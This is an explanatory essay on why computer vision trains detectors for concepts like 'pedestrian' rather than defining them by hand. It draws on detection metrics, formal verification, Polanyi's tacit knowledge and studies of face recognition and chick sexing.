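# Why perceptual concepts are learned rather than defined by hand

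## What is a perceptual concept to a computer?

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that deals with extracting information from images. Many of its programs concern perceptual concepts, which are classes that people recognise by looking, such as "pedestrian", "face" or "hammer". A car with automatic braking, for instance, needs a program that picks out pedestrians in its camera's images. Engineers nearly always train such a program by fitting an adjustable formula to images that people have labelled. The usual explanation is that nobody has managed to write down, in terms a computer could apply, what makes an image show a pedestrian. Judging that explanation requires knowing what those terms are and which parts of a trained program people write themselves.

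### Images as numbers

A camera produces a rectangular grid of numbers called a pixel array. In a grey image, each number gives the brightness of one small square, or pixel, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture (Krishna, 2026), starts with a colour photograph of a cat that is 800 by 600 pixels, or 1,440,000 integers. The array is a vision program's only input, and nothing in it marks where the cat ends and the background begins.

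Pedestrian detection usually works on smaller pieces of an image. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients*, course notes from Duke University, Tomasi uses a grey window 64 pixels wide and 128 tall, which roughly fits a person seen from the front or from the side in mid-stride. Each of the window's 8,192 pixels can take 256 values, so there are 256^8,192 different windows, or about 10^19,728. For comparison, lecture slides from Brown University estimate that all of humanity has seen about 10^20 images, counting three a second through every waking hour of some 106 billion lives.

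Most of those 10^19,728 windows are grey noise that no camera will ever record, but even the realistic ones are too many to list. *80 Million Tiny Images*, a paper by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman on recognising objects by looking up similar pictures in a very large collection, calls the number of possible images "effectively infinite". We therefore can't define "pedestrian" by listing its members, though a short rule could still be possible, since "average brightness above 128" divides all 10^19,728 windows in one line of code. A perceptual concept is harder to define than brightness because its members are scattered among the arrays.

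Comparing a made-up row of eight pixels with four variants shows the scatter. The row crosses the coat of someone standing in front of a pale wall.

| Scene | Pixel values | Values changed | Sum of the changes | Largest step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat | 184 176 168 60 48 56 172 180 | – | – | 116 |
| The same, one pixel to the right | 190 184 176 168 60 48 56 172 | 8 | 274 | 116 |
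| The same, in half the light | 92 88 84 30 24 28 86 90 | 8 | 522 | 58 |
| Pale coat | 184 176 168 210 198 206 172 180 | 3 | 450 | 42 |
| Wall with nobody there | 184 176 168 170 174 170 172 180 | 3 | 350 | 8 |

The first four scenes contain a person and the last does not. A shift of one pixel changes every number, and so does a passing cloud. The new coat changes only the pixels it covers, though a long coat could cover most of the window. It also turns dark-on-light into light-on-dark. When the changes are added up, the empty wall is closer to the original than the images of the same person in a pale coat or in dim light. Krishna demonstrates this with a real portrait and three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original. Real scenes also vary in viewpoint, posture and background clutter, and people differ from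 one another.

### Classifiers, detectors and features

A classifier is a procedure that takes an input and returns the input's class. For example, a pedestrian classifier might take 8,192 numbers and return 1 for "pedestrian" or 0 for "no pedestrian". A detector finds where members of a class appear in a larger image. The traditional design, which Tomasi describes, runs a classifier on one window after another. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, a window that moves 8 pixels at a time has 73 × 45 = 3,285 positions. The detector then repeats the process on shrunken copies of the image, so that people closer to the camera also fit the window, and merges neighbouring hits into one.

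A detector checks about 100,000 windows per image, according to lecture slides from Inria, the French computer science institute. The classifier must therefore be very accurate. If it wrongly accepts one background window in 10,000, the detector produces about ten false hits per image before merging.

Most traditional classifiers base their decisions on features, which are quantities computed from the pixels, rather than on the raw pixels themselves. The last column of the table shows a simple feature, the largest difference between two neighbouring pixels. It is 42 or more in all four scenes with a person and 8 for the bare wall, so a classifier that answers "pedestrian" above 30 gets all five right. Tomasi says a good feature removes what is irrelevant to the label, such as the colour of clothing, shadows or a hat, and keeps whatever distinguishes a person from other things, though he calls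 doing this perfectly wishful thinking. The feature in the table removes irrelevant details but can't reliably distinguish a person from other things, because a dark lamp-post in front of the wall can produce exactly the same eight numbers as a dark coat.

### Training and testing

Training sets some of the numbers in a classifier that a person would otherwise have to choose. The simplest trainable classifier multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. Krishna gives the example of a four-pixel image with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and adding a constant of 1.1 gives a score of −96.8. Another set of weights gives "dog" a score of 437.9. If the picture shows a cat, these weights are bad, and training changes them until the scores agree better with the labels.

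"Better" needs a measure. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L(w) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w).

Here w stands for all the weights, xᵢ is the i-th of m training examples, and yᵢ is its label. The loss ℓ penalises a wrong or low-confidence answer on one example, and R, scaled by λ, penalises more complex models. If ℓ were 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, three mistakes in 100 examples would make the first term 0.03.

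A good score on the training examples is little evidence that a program can label new images. A program that memorises every training image and copies the label of the closest one would score perfectly on them. Researchers therefore keep back a test set of labelled images that are not used in training. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. When designers also have to choose settings themselves, Krishna recommends comparing them on a separate validation set and leaving the test set untouched until the end.

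### How researchers count a detector's errors

To score a detector, people first draw a box around every pedestrian in the test images, and these boxes are called the "ground truth". A detected box counts as correct if it overlaps one of them enough. The usual test divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and requires a ratio of at least one half. Suppose the true box is 64 by 128 pixels and the detected box is the same size but 16 pixels too far to the right. The ratio is 6,144 / 10,240 = 0.6, so the box passes. If it were 32 pixels too far to the right, the ratio would be one third and the box would fail.

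A box that matches no pedestrian is a false positive. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pedestrian detectors perform across poses and degrees of occlusion, also counts a second box on an already matched pedestrian as a false positive. A pedestrian without a matching box is a miss, and the miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of real pedestrians. If 100 test images contain 200 pedestrians and the detector finds 170, its miss rate is 30/200, or 15%.

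That figure means little by itself, because the detector gives each box a confidence score and its user chooses the minimum score for a box to count. A lower threshold catches more pedestrians but also produces more false positives. Researchers therefore report the miss rate at a stated number of false positives per image. With 10 false boxes in those 100 images, the detector has a miss rate of 15% at 0.1 false positives per image. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 as a reasonable working condition for a real system. This seems lenient for a car, because a camera that takes 30 images a second would produce three false boxes a second, which a later stage would have to filter out.

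*From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), a survey, gives two other measures that each reduce the whole trade-off to one number. The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image. With only three settings and miss rates of 40%, 20% and 10%, it would be 20%.

Average precision is based on precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that it finds. An example in lecture slides from the University of Washington has one correct box, two false ones and one missed object, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. To calculate average precision in its simplest form, one ranks the boxes by confidence, takes the precision of the list down to each correct box, and divides the sum of these precisions by the number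 of real objects. If there are three pedestrians and six boxes, and the first, third and fifth boxes are correct, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, and the average precision is 76%. If the three correct boxes came last, it would be 38%.

None of these measures accounts for how much an error matters. A badly placed box around a real pedestrian counts the same as a box around empty road, and *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes a separate count of "ghost detections" because not all false positives are equally disruptive. The measures compare a detector's boxes with boxes that people drew by eye on a finite set of images, and they include no definition of "pedestrian".

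### Specification and formal verification

In most of engineering, people check a system against a specification, a statement of what it must do. For example, a program that sorts a list of numbers must output exactly the numbers in the input, including repeats, with no number smaller than the one before it. For the input 3, 1, 2, the only correct output is 1, 2, 3. The specification doesn't include a sorting method, and many different methods satisfy it.

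Without the second clause, the specification is only partial. Every correct sorting program meets it, but so does a program that returns 0, 0, 0 whatever the input. Partial specifications can still be useful. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a program that decides on loans. One might require that if applicant B gets a loan, then applicant A, who has a higher income and is otherwise identical, gets one too. This requirement doesn't settle who should get a loan, but a single pair of applicants can be enough to show that a program violates it.

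Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The output is yes or no, and a no normally comes with a counterexample, which is a run in which the property fails. For the program that always returns zeros, the list 3, 1, 2 is a counterexample to the full sorting specification. Testing a sorting program on 10,000 lists checks only those lists, whereas a proof covers every possible list. Chip designers use such methods routinely, and the classic successes include device drivers and the protocols that keep several processors' copies of the same memory consistent.

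All of this requires a precise property to prove. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry ask what that property would be for the module in a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. A labelled test set cannot serve as the property, since it gives the right answer only for the images it contains.

### Three degrees of hand-definition

People write some part of every vision program, trained or not, but how much they write varies greatly. We can usefully distinguish three degrees.

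At the first degree, a person writes the decision rule itself, including its thresholds. "Pedestrian if the largest step between neighbours exceeds 30" is such a rule, although a poor one. A rule of this kind needs no labelled examples, and anyone who reads it can work out why a given window passed.

At the second degree, a person chooses the formulas for the features, and training sets the weights on them. A designer might compute the largest step in each of a window's 128 rows, then use labelled examples to set 128 weights and a threshold. The histograms of oriented gradients in Tomasi's notes, which summarise edge directions in small patches, also belong to this degree. Learning is limited here because two windows with identical feature values receive the same answer whatever the weights are. Tomasi shows a similar case, in which a detector found a car in an image patch that obviously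 contained none. The patch's feature values resembled those of a car, and he blames the design of the feature, not the training set or the classifier.

At the third degree, the features are also learned in training. People write a neural network's architecture (the sequence of operations, with the numbers in them left open), the training objective, and the labels. The *Introduction* to the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes this approach for a speaker that responds to the word "Alexa". Its readers could not program a computer to recognise the word, but they recognise it themselves, so they can label recordings to train a flexible program's parameters. The concept enters only through the labels. Labellers may well have written instructions, for example on whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian, but the instructions are for someone who can already tell a person from a lamp-post.

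The boundaries between the degrees are not sharp. Tomasi remarks that the evidence for preferring one step in the computation of his feature to the alternatives is "entirely empirical". A designer who tries several formulas and keeps the one with the fewest misses has used labelled examples to choose a formula, much as training uses them to choose weights.

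## Would a full definition of "pedestrian" already be a detector?

Engineers usually justify training by arguing that if somebody could state exactly which pixel arrays show a pedestrian, a computer could apply that definition to every window of an image, and there would be nothing left to learn.

1. A complete definition of "pedestrian" settles, for every possible input, whether it belongs to the class.
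2. If the definition refers only to pixels, applying it requires nothing but the pixel array.
3. If a computer can also work through it in a reasonable time, a program can apply it to any window.
4. A program that takes a window and returns the right answer is a pedestrian classifier, and running it on one window after another makes a detector.
5. Nobody has a definition that meets these conditions.
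6. A pedestrian classifier must therefore come from somewhere else, and the known alternative is training on labelled images.

The claim that a full definition of "pedestrian" would already be a detector is close to true by the meaning of the terms. The claim that nobody has such a definition is factual, and a clever enough programmer could disprove it by writing one. The conclusion also assumes that any program not based on a complete definition must be trained.

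### Who makes the argument

A lecture slide by Abu-Mostafa, who teaches machine learning at the California Institute of Technology, lists three conditions for using learning: a pattern exists, "we cannot pin it down mathematically", and we have data on it. The textbook *Learning From Data* (Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin, 2012) illustrates the second condition with trees. A three-year-old can usually tell whether a picture has a tree in it, but a thirty-year-old will probably struggle to define a tree.

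Their contrasting case is a vending machine that recognises coins by size and mass. One can train it on labelled coins. Alternatively, one can get each coin's specifications and the number in circulation from the United States Mint, add a physical model of wear and measurement error, and calculate the most probable denomination for any reading. They call this second method design, and it needs no sample coins. Lin, one of the three, words the middle condition more cautiously in his course *Machine Learning Foundations*, as "no programmable (easy) definition". The word "easy" leaves open the possibility that a definition exists but is hard to find.

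Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, turn the argument into a rule for carmakers. Before training anything, developers should check whether they can specify a safety requirement completely, and if they can, they should program it instead. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" passes this test because radar or laser sensors and some signal processing are enough to meet it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" does not, because it is unclear which conditions are necessary and sufficient for being a pedestrian.

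Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) argue most directly that a full definition would already be a detector, in *CAMUS*, a proposal for verifying vision systems with the help of simulators. They point out that to state formally that a car has detected and avoided every pedestrian in an image, one has to know whether the image contains pedestrians and where. Anyone who could extract this from the image without mistakes would already have solved the problem of detecting pedestrians.

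### From the dictionary to the pixels

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, starts with the Merriam-Webster definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". This excludes people in wheelchairs, whom a car must also avoid, so the white paper replaces "pedestrian" with "person". The dictionary then defines "person" as "human", which doesn't help much. The white paper concludes that one keeps swapping terms for supposedly more primitive ones "without ever reaching a fixed point".

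A dictionary definition that requires a pedestrian to be on foot leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Delseny and colleagues concede in a footnote that one may consider the wording simply invalid here, not only ambiguous. Better wording could fix that, and a longer definition could also include someone waiting at the kerb. But rewording would not solve the separate problem that no English definition gives a program something it can calculate. Delseny and colleagues add that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness, and that it shows up most where there is a large gap between the concept and the data, as there is between "human" and an image.

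Some chains of definitions end in operations a computer can perform. A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, "divisible" means that the division leaves no remainder, and a processor can calculate remainders. For "pedestrian", the chain would have to end in operations on pixel values.

Salay and Czarnecki take it one link further with a formula in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties:

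Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

Here I is the image, ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". The formula is meant to be true when the image shows an object with two legs, a torso, two arms and a head, suitably connected. The last two clauses stop it from counting one leg or one arm twice. The formula has two omissions, both easy to correct. It has no clause for posture, although Salay and Czarnecki also want the object to be standing. It also leaves the head out of "Connected", so a mannequin with a detached head would satisfy it.

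Even the corrected formula would not be complete. Salay and Czarnecki offer it only as a sufficient condition, meaning that whatever satisfies it is very probably a pedestrian. A pedestrian in a wheelchair who has lost an arm and whose head is hidden behind another object would not satisfy it. Salay and Czarnecki also give a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, but the two conditions together leave many cases undecided. For example, a dustbin and a woman visible only from the waist up behind a parked car are both under 8 feet tall with no legs showing.

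The larger difficulty is that a computer can't evaluate "Leg", "Torso", "Arm" or "Head" any more than it could evaluate "Pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The definition replaces one undefined word with four, and each needs its own definition in terms of pixels.

We can try to define "leg" using only quantities a processor can calculate, so that no further definitions are needed. In a window 64 pixels wide and 128 tall, let a leg be a region between two roughly vertical edges that are 8 to 16 pixels apart and at least 40 pixels long. This definition includes lamp-posts, tree trunks and drainpipes. It excludes a leg in mid-stride, which is too slanted, and a leg under a long coat, which has no edges of its own. Allowing more slant lets in handrails. Requiring a foot at the lower end would exclude the drainpipe, but then "foot" needs a definition too.

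A programmer can end the regress of definitions at any step by writing a formula over pixels, but every such formula anyone has tried misclassifies some images. Making the rest of a requirement more precise doesn't help. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), for example, has a sample requirement that no detected box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that can hold the entire pedestrian, which still leaves "pedestrian" undefined.

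### A trained network is already a formula

If every window has a right answer, then a table with one entry for each of the 10^19,728 windows is a complete definition of "pedestrian". This table exists as a mathematical object, although nobody will ever fill it in. The claim that nobody can write down a formula for "pedestrian" is therefore false if taken literally.

Trained classifiers are formulas that people actually have. For a window of 8,192 pixels, a weighted sum with a threshold takes 8,193 numbers, which fit in a small file. A neural network's formula is much longer, but it is also arithmetic in a fixed order, and it gives an answer for every window. Salay and Czarnecki count a specification as complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input. A trained network's weights meet that condition.

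If a network's weights are the definition of "pedestrian", its miss rate is 0%, however many people it rejects. Suppose it rejects a window that shows a man pushing a pram. By that definition the man isn't a pedestrian, so the rejection isn't a miss. A second network, trained from different starting weights, would classify some windows differently and would also have a miss rate of 0% if its weights were the definition. Salay and Czarnecki make a similar point about training data. They don't accept training as a form of verification, because a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm.

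A specification needs more than completeness. By their four requirements, it should cover a large set of cases at once, have a formally defined meaning, let a person grasp the limits of the set by examining it, and let software answer questions about it. The giant table fails the first requirement because it only lists cases. A trained network covers a vast set of image windows, has an exact meaning, and lets software answer some questions about it. But it fails the third, because nobody can look at 8,193 weights, let alone millions, and tell whether a person in a pale coat against a pale wall falls inside the set.

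The claim that nobody has a definition should therefore be narrowed to say that nobody has one that people can understand and can judge to be right without running it on images and comparing its answers with their own. The argument still holds, because a definition that people understand could be run as a classifier just as well as one they don't.

### A person and a poster

"A person going on foot" defines a pedestrian by facts about the world, and the definition could be made quite good. "A living human being who is not in or on a vehicle" settles most cases for anyone who can walk up and look, and a few extra clauses could deal with scooters and wheelchairs. However, different scenes can produce the same pixel values in an image.

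At the right distance and in the right light, a life-size photograph of a man, printed on a board at the roadside, can give the camera the same 8,192 numbers as the man himself. A classifier returns one answer per array, so it must be wrong about either the board or the man. No function of a single pixel array can agree with the definition in both cases. More knowledge would not remove this limit, but it applies equally to trained and hand-written classifiers, so it gives no reason to prefer learning.

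Salay and Czarnecki write the pedestrian classifier as a function from pixel arrays to yes or no, according to whether a pedestrian is present. This notation works only if the array determines the answer, and their own examples show that it may not. They suggest a rule that a pedestrian can't be in a shop window, since a figure there may be a mannequin, and they note that such rules generally need information about the wider situation.

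The height condition has the same problem. In a simple camera model, an object's height in pixels is f × H / Z, where H is its real height, Z is its distance and f is a constant of the camera. With f = 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 17 metres is 100 pixels high. A statue 3.4 metres tall at 34 metres is also 100 pixels high. The rule "less than 8 feet tall" distinguishes the person from the statue, but a detector can't apply it to the image without some further clue to distance.

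One solution is to define the class by appearance, so that an image shows a pedestrian if people who look at it see one. The board then counts as a pedestrian whenever viewers mistake it for one. Researchers already score detectors in a similar way, by comparing their output with boxes that people drew. But this definition depends on human vision, so writing it in terms of pixels would require specifying what people respond to when they look at an image.

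Another solution is to ask for the most probable answer, as in the vending machine that works from the Mint's specifications. Suppose 1,000 street scenes all produce the same array of pixels, and 990 of them contain a real person while 10 contain a printed one. Answering "pedestrian" is wrong for 10 of the 1,000 scenes, and no classifier can do better from that image alone. The target is now well defined, but it depends on how common life-size advertisements showing people are. If a city put up enough of them, the right answer for the same array would change from "pedestrian" to "not a pedestrian".

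### When a definition is not yet an algorithm

One objection to the whole argument comes from sorting. The specification of sorting is complete but doesn't include a method for sorting. Similarly, even with a complete definition of "pedestrian", we might still have to write the detector.

A general way to turn such a specification into a program is to try every possible output and check each one. For a list of three numbers, that means checking at most six orders. For 20 numbers there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and a computer that checked a billion per second could need 77 years. Practical sorting algorithms are designed to avoid this search.

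A yes/no question has only two possible answers, so a program that can check whether "yes" is right can answer the question by returning "yes" if the check succeeds and "no" otherwise. The checker is already a classifier and doesn't need to search for an answer. The objection from sorting therefore fails for pedestrians, as long as each check finishes in a reasonable time.

In *Homework # 1*, Abu-Mostafa (2012) asks students which of four problems are best suited to machine learning. The list includes classifying numbers as prime or non-prime and detecting credit card fraud. Primes look like a poor candidate because their definition is also a test. To test 91, one can try dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and find that 7 divides it. But for a number with 200 digits, the same test may take 10^100 divisions. Mathematicians have found much faster tests and proved that they agree with the definition.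 The definition alone did not provide a usable classifier for such large numbers, but the remaining work was mathematics and required no labelled examples.

Computer graphics supplies a definition of "pedestrian" with the same weakness. A simulator is a program that turns the description of a scene into an image. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write it as a function g. Its input s lists the properties of the road, the weather, the number and positions of the pedestrians and so on, and its output g(s) is a pixel array. With this notation we can write:

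x shows a pedestrian if and only if there is a scene s that contains a pedestrian and for which g(s) = x.

Every term is formal, and the definition classifies every pixel array, but not yet correctly. If a scene contains a pedestrian hidden behind a van, g produces an ordinary picture of a van. By the definition, then, every picture of a van big enough to hide someone shows a pedestrian. One can fix this inside the simulator by rendering the scene twice, with and without the pedestrian, and requiring that at least, say, 200 pixels differ.

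Other repairs are harder. A simulated image will hardly ever match a real photograph in all 8,192 values, so "g(s) = x" has to become "g(s) is close enough to x". That requires a better measure of closeness than the sum of the pixel changes, which already failed for the two coats and the empty wall. Somebody also has to build the bodies, clothes and ways of walking into the simulator. Girard-Satabin and colleagues observe that choosing a simulator's settings for a pedestrian amounts to specifying what a pedestrian looks like in that simulator. Much of the definition of "pedestrian" is then inside g, and if its designers fit the bodies to measurements of real people, that part of the definition is learned.

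Searching every possible scene would also take too long. If 20 numbers describe a scene and each can take 10 values, there are 10^20 scenes, and a computer that rendered a billion images per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all for a single window. Girard-Satabin and colleagues expect a realistic simulator to have thousands or even millions of variables. Smarter search methods could skip most of the scenes, but finding one that does so reliably is much the same problem as writing the detector.

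A "yes" is also easier to check than a "no". If someone supplies a scene as evidence that a window shows a pedestrian, one rendering can confirm it, but confirming that the window shows none means ruling out all 10^20 scenes. Similarly, given the factor 7, a single division proves that 91 is not prime. A definition turns directly into a classifier only when a program can check both answers with a feasible amount of work.

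Girard-Satabin and colleagues avoid this search by running the simulator forwards, from scene to image. They want to prove statements of the form "for every scene s, property Φ holds of s and f(g(s))", where g is the simulator and f is the trained program. Because s already lists the pedestrians, they can compare the program's output with the scene without having to recognise anything in the image. As a demonstration, they trained a small network on a toy driving problem and proved that it always captures the relevant information. Such a proof covers every image the simulator can generate, but it doesn't extend to photographs of real streets.

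### Learning a function that is already known

The argument is that a concept has to be learned if nobody can define it. Engineers sometimes use learning even when a definition is available, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated a large table that gives each possible manoeuvre a score in each listed situation. For those situations, a program can look up the answer. The table needs a lot of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce its scores using much less. The training examples came from the table, not from human labellers, so learning served to compress a definition that its users already had.

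The networks' inputs are also easy to describe. As Girard-Satabin and colleagues stress, they are facts such as the other aircraft's position, which the system gets from its sensors and from communication with ground operators, so the problem of perception doesn't arise. Each number has a stated meaning, so one can write safety properties as inequalities between inputs and outputs. For instance, one might require that "no manoeuvre" get the best score whenever the other aircraft is beyond a certain distance and flying away. This requirement uses only quantities that the network receives or produces. The corresponding requirement for a pedestrian detector would begin "whenever the image shows a pedestrian", and no combination of the detector's inputs has that meaning.

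Researchers have used a program called Reluplex to prove several properties of this kind for ACAS Xu networks. The networks consist of weighted sums and steps that replace a negative number with zero. Each of these steps has two cases, depending on whether its input is negative. A network with 50 such steps has up to 2^50 combinations of cases, or about 10^15, and each combination is a separate set of linear inequalities. Reluplex splits a step into its two cases only when the proof requires it. The problem remains very hard in the worst case, but the method succeeded for these networks. It would not help with pedestrian detection, even on a much faster computer, until somebody supplied the property to prove.

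Coins are a smaller example of the same point. Abu-Mostafa and colleagues say that both learning and design may be viable in some applications, without claiming that either is better there. Lin lists other motives for machine learning, such as the need to make decisions faster than a human can, as in high-frequency trading. Salay and Czarnecki do prefer programming wherever a complete specification exists, but for safety, not because learning would be impossible. Their rule depends on whether developers can "acceptably" program the requirement, which seems to allow learning in a case like ACAS Xu, where the table needs too much memory.

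### What the argument proves

The argument does prove that anyone who had a complete definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and could evaluate it quickly on a computer, would have a classifier without any training. So as long as the best available detectors make mistakes that their designers don't know how to remove, the designers can't have such a definition.

The claim that no such definition exists at all is much stronger, and researchers disagree on how strongly to put it. Delseny and colleagues call the unambiguous definition of "pedestrian" an open issue. Girard-Satabin and colleagues expect any handmade characterisation to be "very tiresome to build, and still incomplete". Salay and Czarnecki call the concept unspecifiable. Seshia and colleagues, in their paper on verified AI, describe formal specifications for learned components as hard to write, and perhaps impossible if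 the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human. None of them offers a proof; they report that nobody has written such a definition and that they see no way to do it.

The success of trained networks is some evidence against the strongest of these claims. A network whose labels match human labels on most images shows that a formula of manageable size can come close to human judgement. This makes it implausible that no formula could capture the class, though it doesn't show that a short or readable one could.

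The lack of a complete definition also doesn't show that a detector must be trained. Trained detectors have no complete definition either, and they too miss people and report people who aren't there. The alternative is a hand-written rule that is also incomplete and makes mistakes, and the argument doesn't establish which of the two makes fewer. If a hand-written rule missed 10% of pedestrians and a trained detector missed 15% at the same rate of false alarms, the missing definition would be no reason to choose the trained detector.

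## Can people say how they recognise things?

A programmer can't get a working definition of "pedestrian" by asking people how they recognise one and turning their answers into code, even though nearly every sighted adult can do it. The best-known explanation of why this fails comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher.

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others, or even a million, but usually can't say how we do it. He called such knowledge tacit, meaning that a person uses it but can't put most of it into words. Someone can say that a friend has a beard and a crooked nose, for instance, but that description also fits many strangers.

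Polanyi also tried to explain why people can't put this knowledge into words. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, illustrates his explanation with a portrait of the civil rights campaigner Ida B. Wells that an artist assembled from many small photographs. Viewers see Wells when they take in the whole, but lose sight of her when they examine one photograph, which shows another woman. In Polanyi's terms, we attend from the details to the face, and the details stop helping us see the face once we attend to them. Listing a friend's features is therefore a different activity from spotting her in a crowd.

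People often teach each other to recognise things by pointing at examples, as when a birdwatcher shows a child several wrens. Polanyi argues that this kind of teaching depends on the pupil's own intelligence, because the pupil has to work out what the examples have in common. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher was unable to say. Labelled training images also supply examples, and a fitting procedure takes the pupil's place in finding what they have in common.

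### Describing a face

Since Polanyi, psychologists have measured how describing a face affects people's ability to recognise it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes of another task, half of them wrote a description of the robber and the rest listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to find the robber in a line-up of eight photographs. The success rate was 25 percentage points lower among those who had described him. The gap was 22 points in another version, where people wrote the description straight after the video and had a ten-minute break before the line-up.

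This is surprising, because rehearsing something usually helps people remember it. But the samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point gap ran from less than 1 point to 44.

Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated both versions in many laboratories, using the original video and line-up. Participants spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals. They also did a 20-minute crossword. The gaps below are in percentage points.

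| Order of tasks | Gap in 1990 | Gap in 2014 | 95% confidence interval | Laboratories in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, crossword, description, line-up | 25 | 16.31 | 12.14 to 20.47 | 22 |
| Video, description, crossword, line-up | 22 | 4.01 | 0.87 to 7.15 | 31 |

The organisers had meant to copy the first order, with the description just before the line-up, but by mistake they ran the second, with the crossword in between. They added the first order after a participating laboratory noticed the error, before anyone had analysed the results. In the first order, the description harmed performance at the line-up in all 22 laboratories. In the second, no single laboratory could distinguish the effect from zero, and it appeared only in the pooled data.

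The smaller gap after a break fits the hypothesis in *At a Loss from Words* that a description overshadows the visual memory without erasing it. But swapping the tasks also changed how long people waited before describing the robber, so the comparison doesn't show which delay matters.

The description may also have made people more cautious. The robber was always in the line-up, but participants could answer "not present". Among those who got it wrong, people who had described him were more likely than the others to give this answer rather than pick an innocent face. Someone who remembered the robber well but had become reluctant to accuse anybody would therefore be counted as failing to recognise him. Alogna and colleagues say that line-ups without the robber would help separate caution from damaged memory.

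These experiments give Polanyi limited support. If a written description held everything that people use to recognise a face, we wouldn't expect writing one to make them worse at recognising it. But the replications didn't test whether a stranger could find the robber from the descriptions, which would measure more directly how much people can put into words. They also tested recognition of one man, whom participants had seen in a 44-second video, and recognising an individual is a different task from recognising a class such as "pedestrian".

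### Sexing day-old chicks

Chick sexing is closer to the pedestrian problem, because it requires sorting unfamiliar individuals into classes by sight. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but visible differences such as the comb appear only after about a month. Professional sexers open the vent of a day-old chick and look at a bead about the size of a pinhead. They sort around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

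Chicken sexing became a standard example of knowledge that nobody can put into words. Horsey (2002) reports in *The Art of Chicken Sexing* that experts say they have no idea how they decide in many cases. One sexer told Horsey that a colleague had once said to him, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (quoted in *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, a post on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing).

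Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested how much of the skill of sexing chicks can be written on one page. Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 photographs of chicks' vents on and off for almost two decades without finding what distinguished the sexes. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in each photograph. They compared the circled regions and saw that the males' were convex and the females' were flat or concave. Some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy", and Carlson agreed with a sketch of the difference.

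They turned this into an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. The instructions were to find two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or slightly above. A male's bead would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's would be flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Sketches showed examples of each.

Thirty-six students and university staff with no experience of chicks judged the 18 photographs, half of which showed males, and received no feedback. Half of the participants then read the sheet, and all 36 judged the photographs again in a new order. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, judged the same photographs.

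| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

After the instruction, the novices also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on individual photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82, so the novices seem to have learned from the sheet much of what the professionals were using.

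But a minute's reading did not turn novices into professional sexers. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types. When each type is weighted by how often it occurs, the professionals' expected accuracy is 84.1% and the instructed novices' is 89.8%, both well below what professionals achieve at work. A sexer can press on a live chick's bead and watch its shape change, which a photograph doesn't allow. One female bead looked convex from the camera's angle and fooled all five professionals. Another weakness is that Biederman and Shiffrar tested the rule on the same 18 photographs they had used to work it out.

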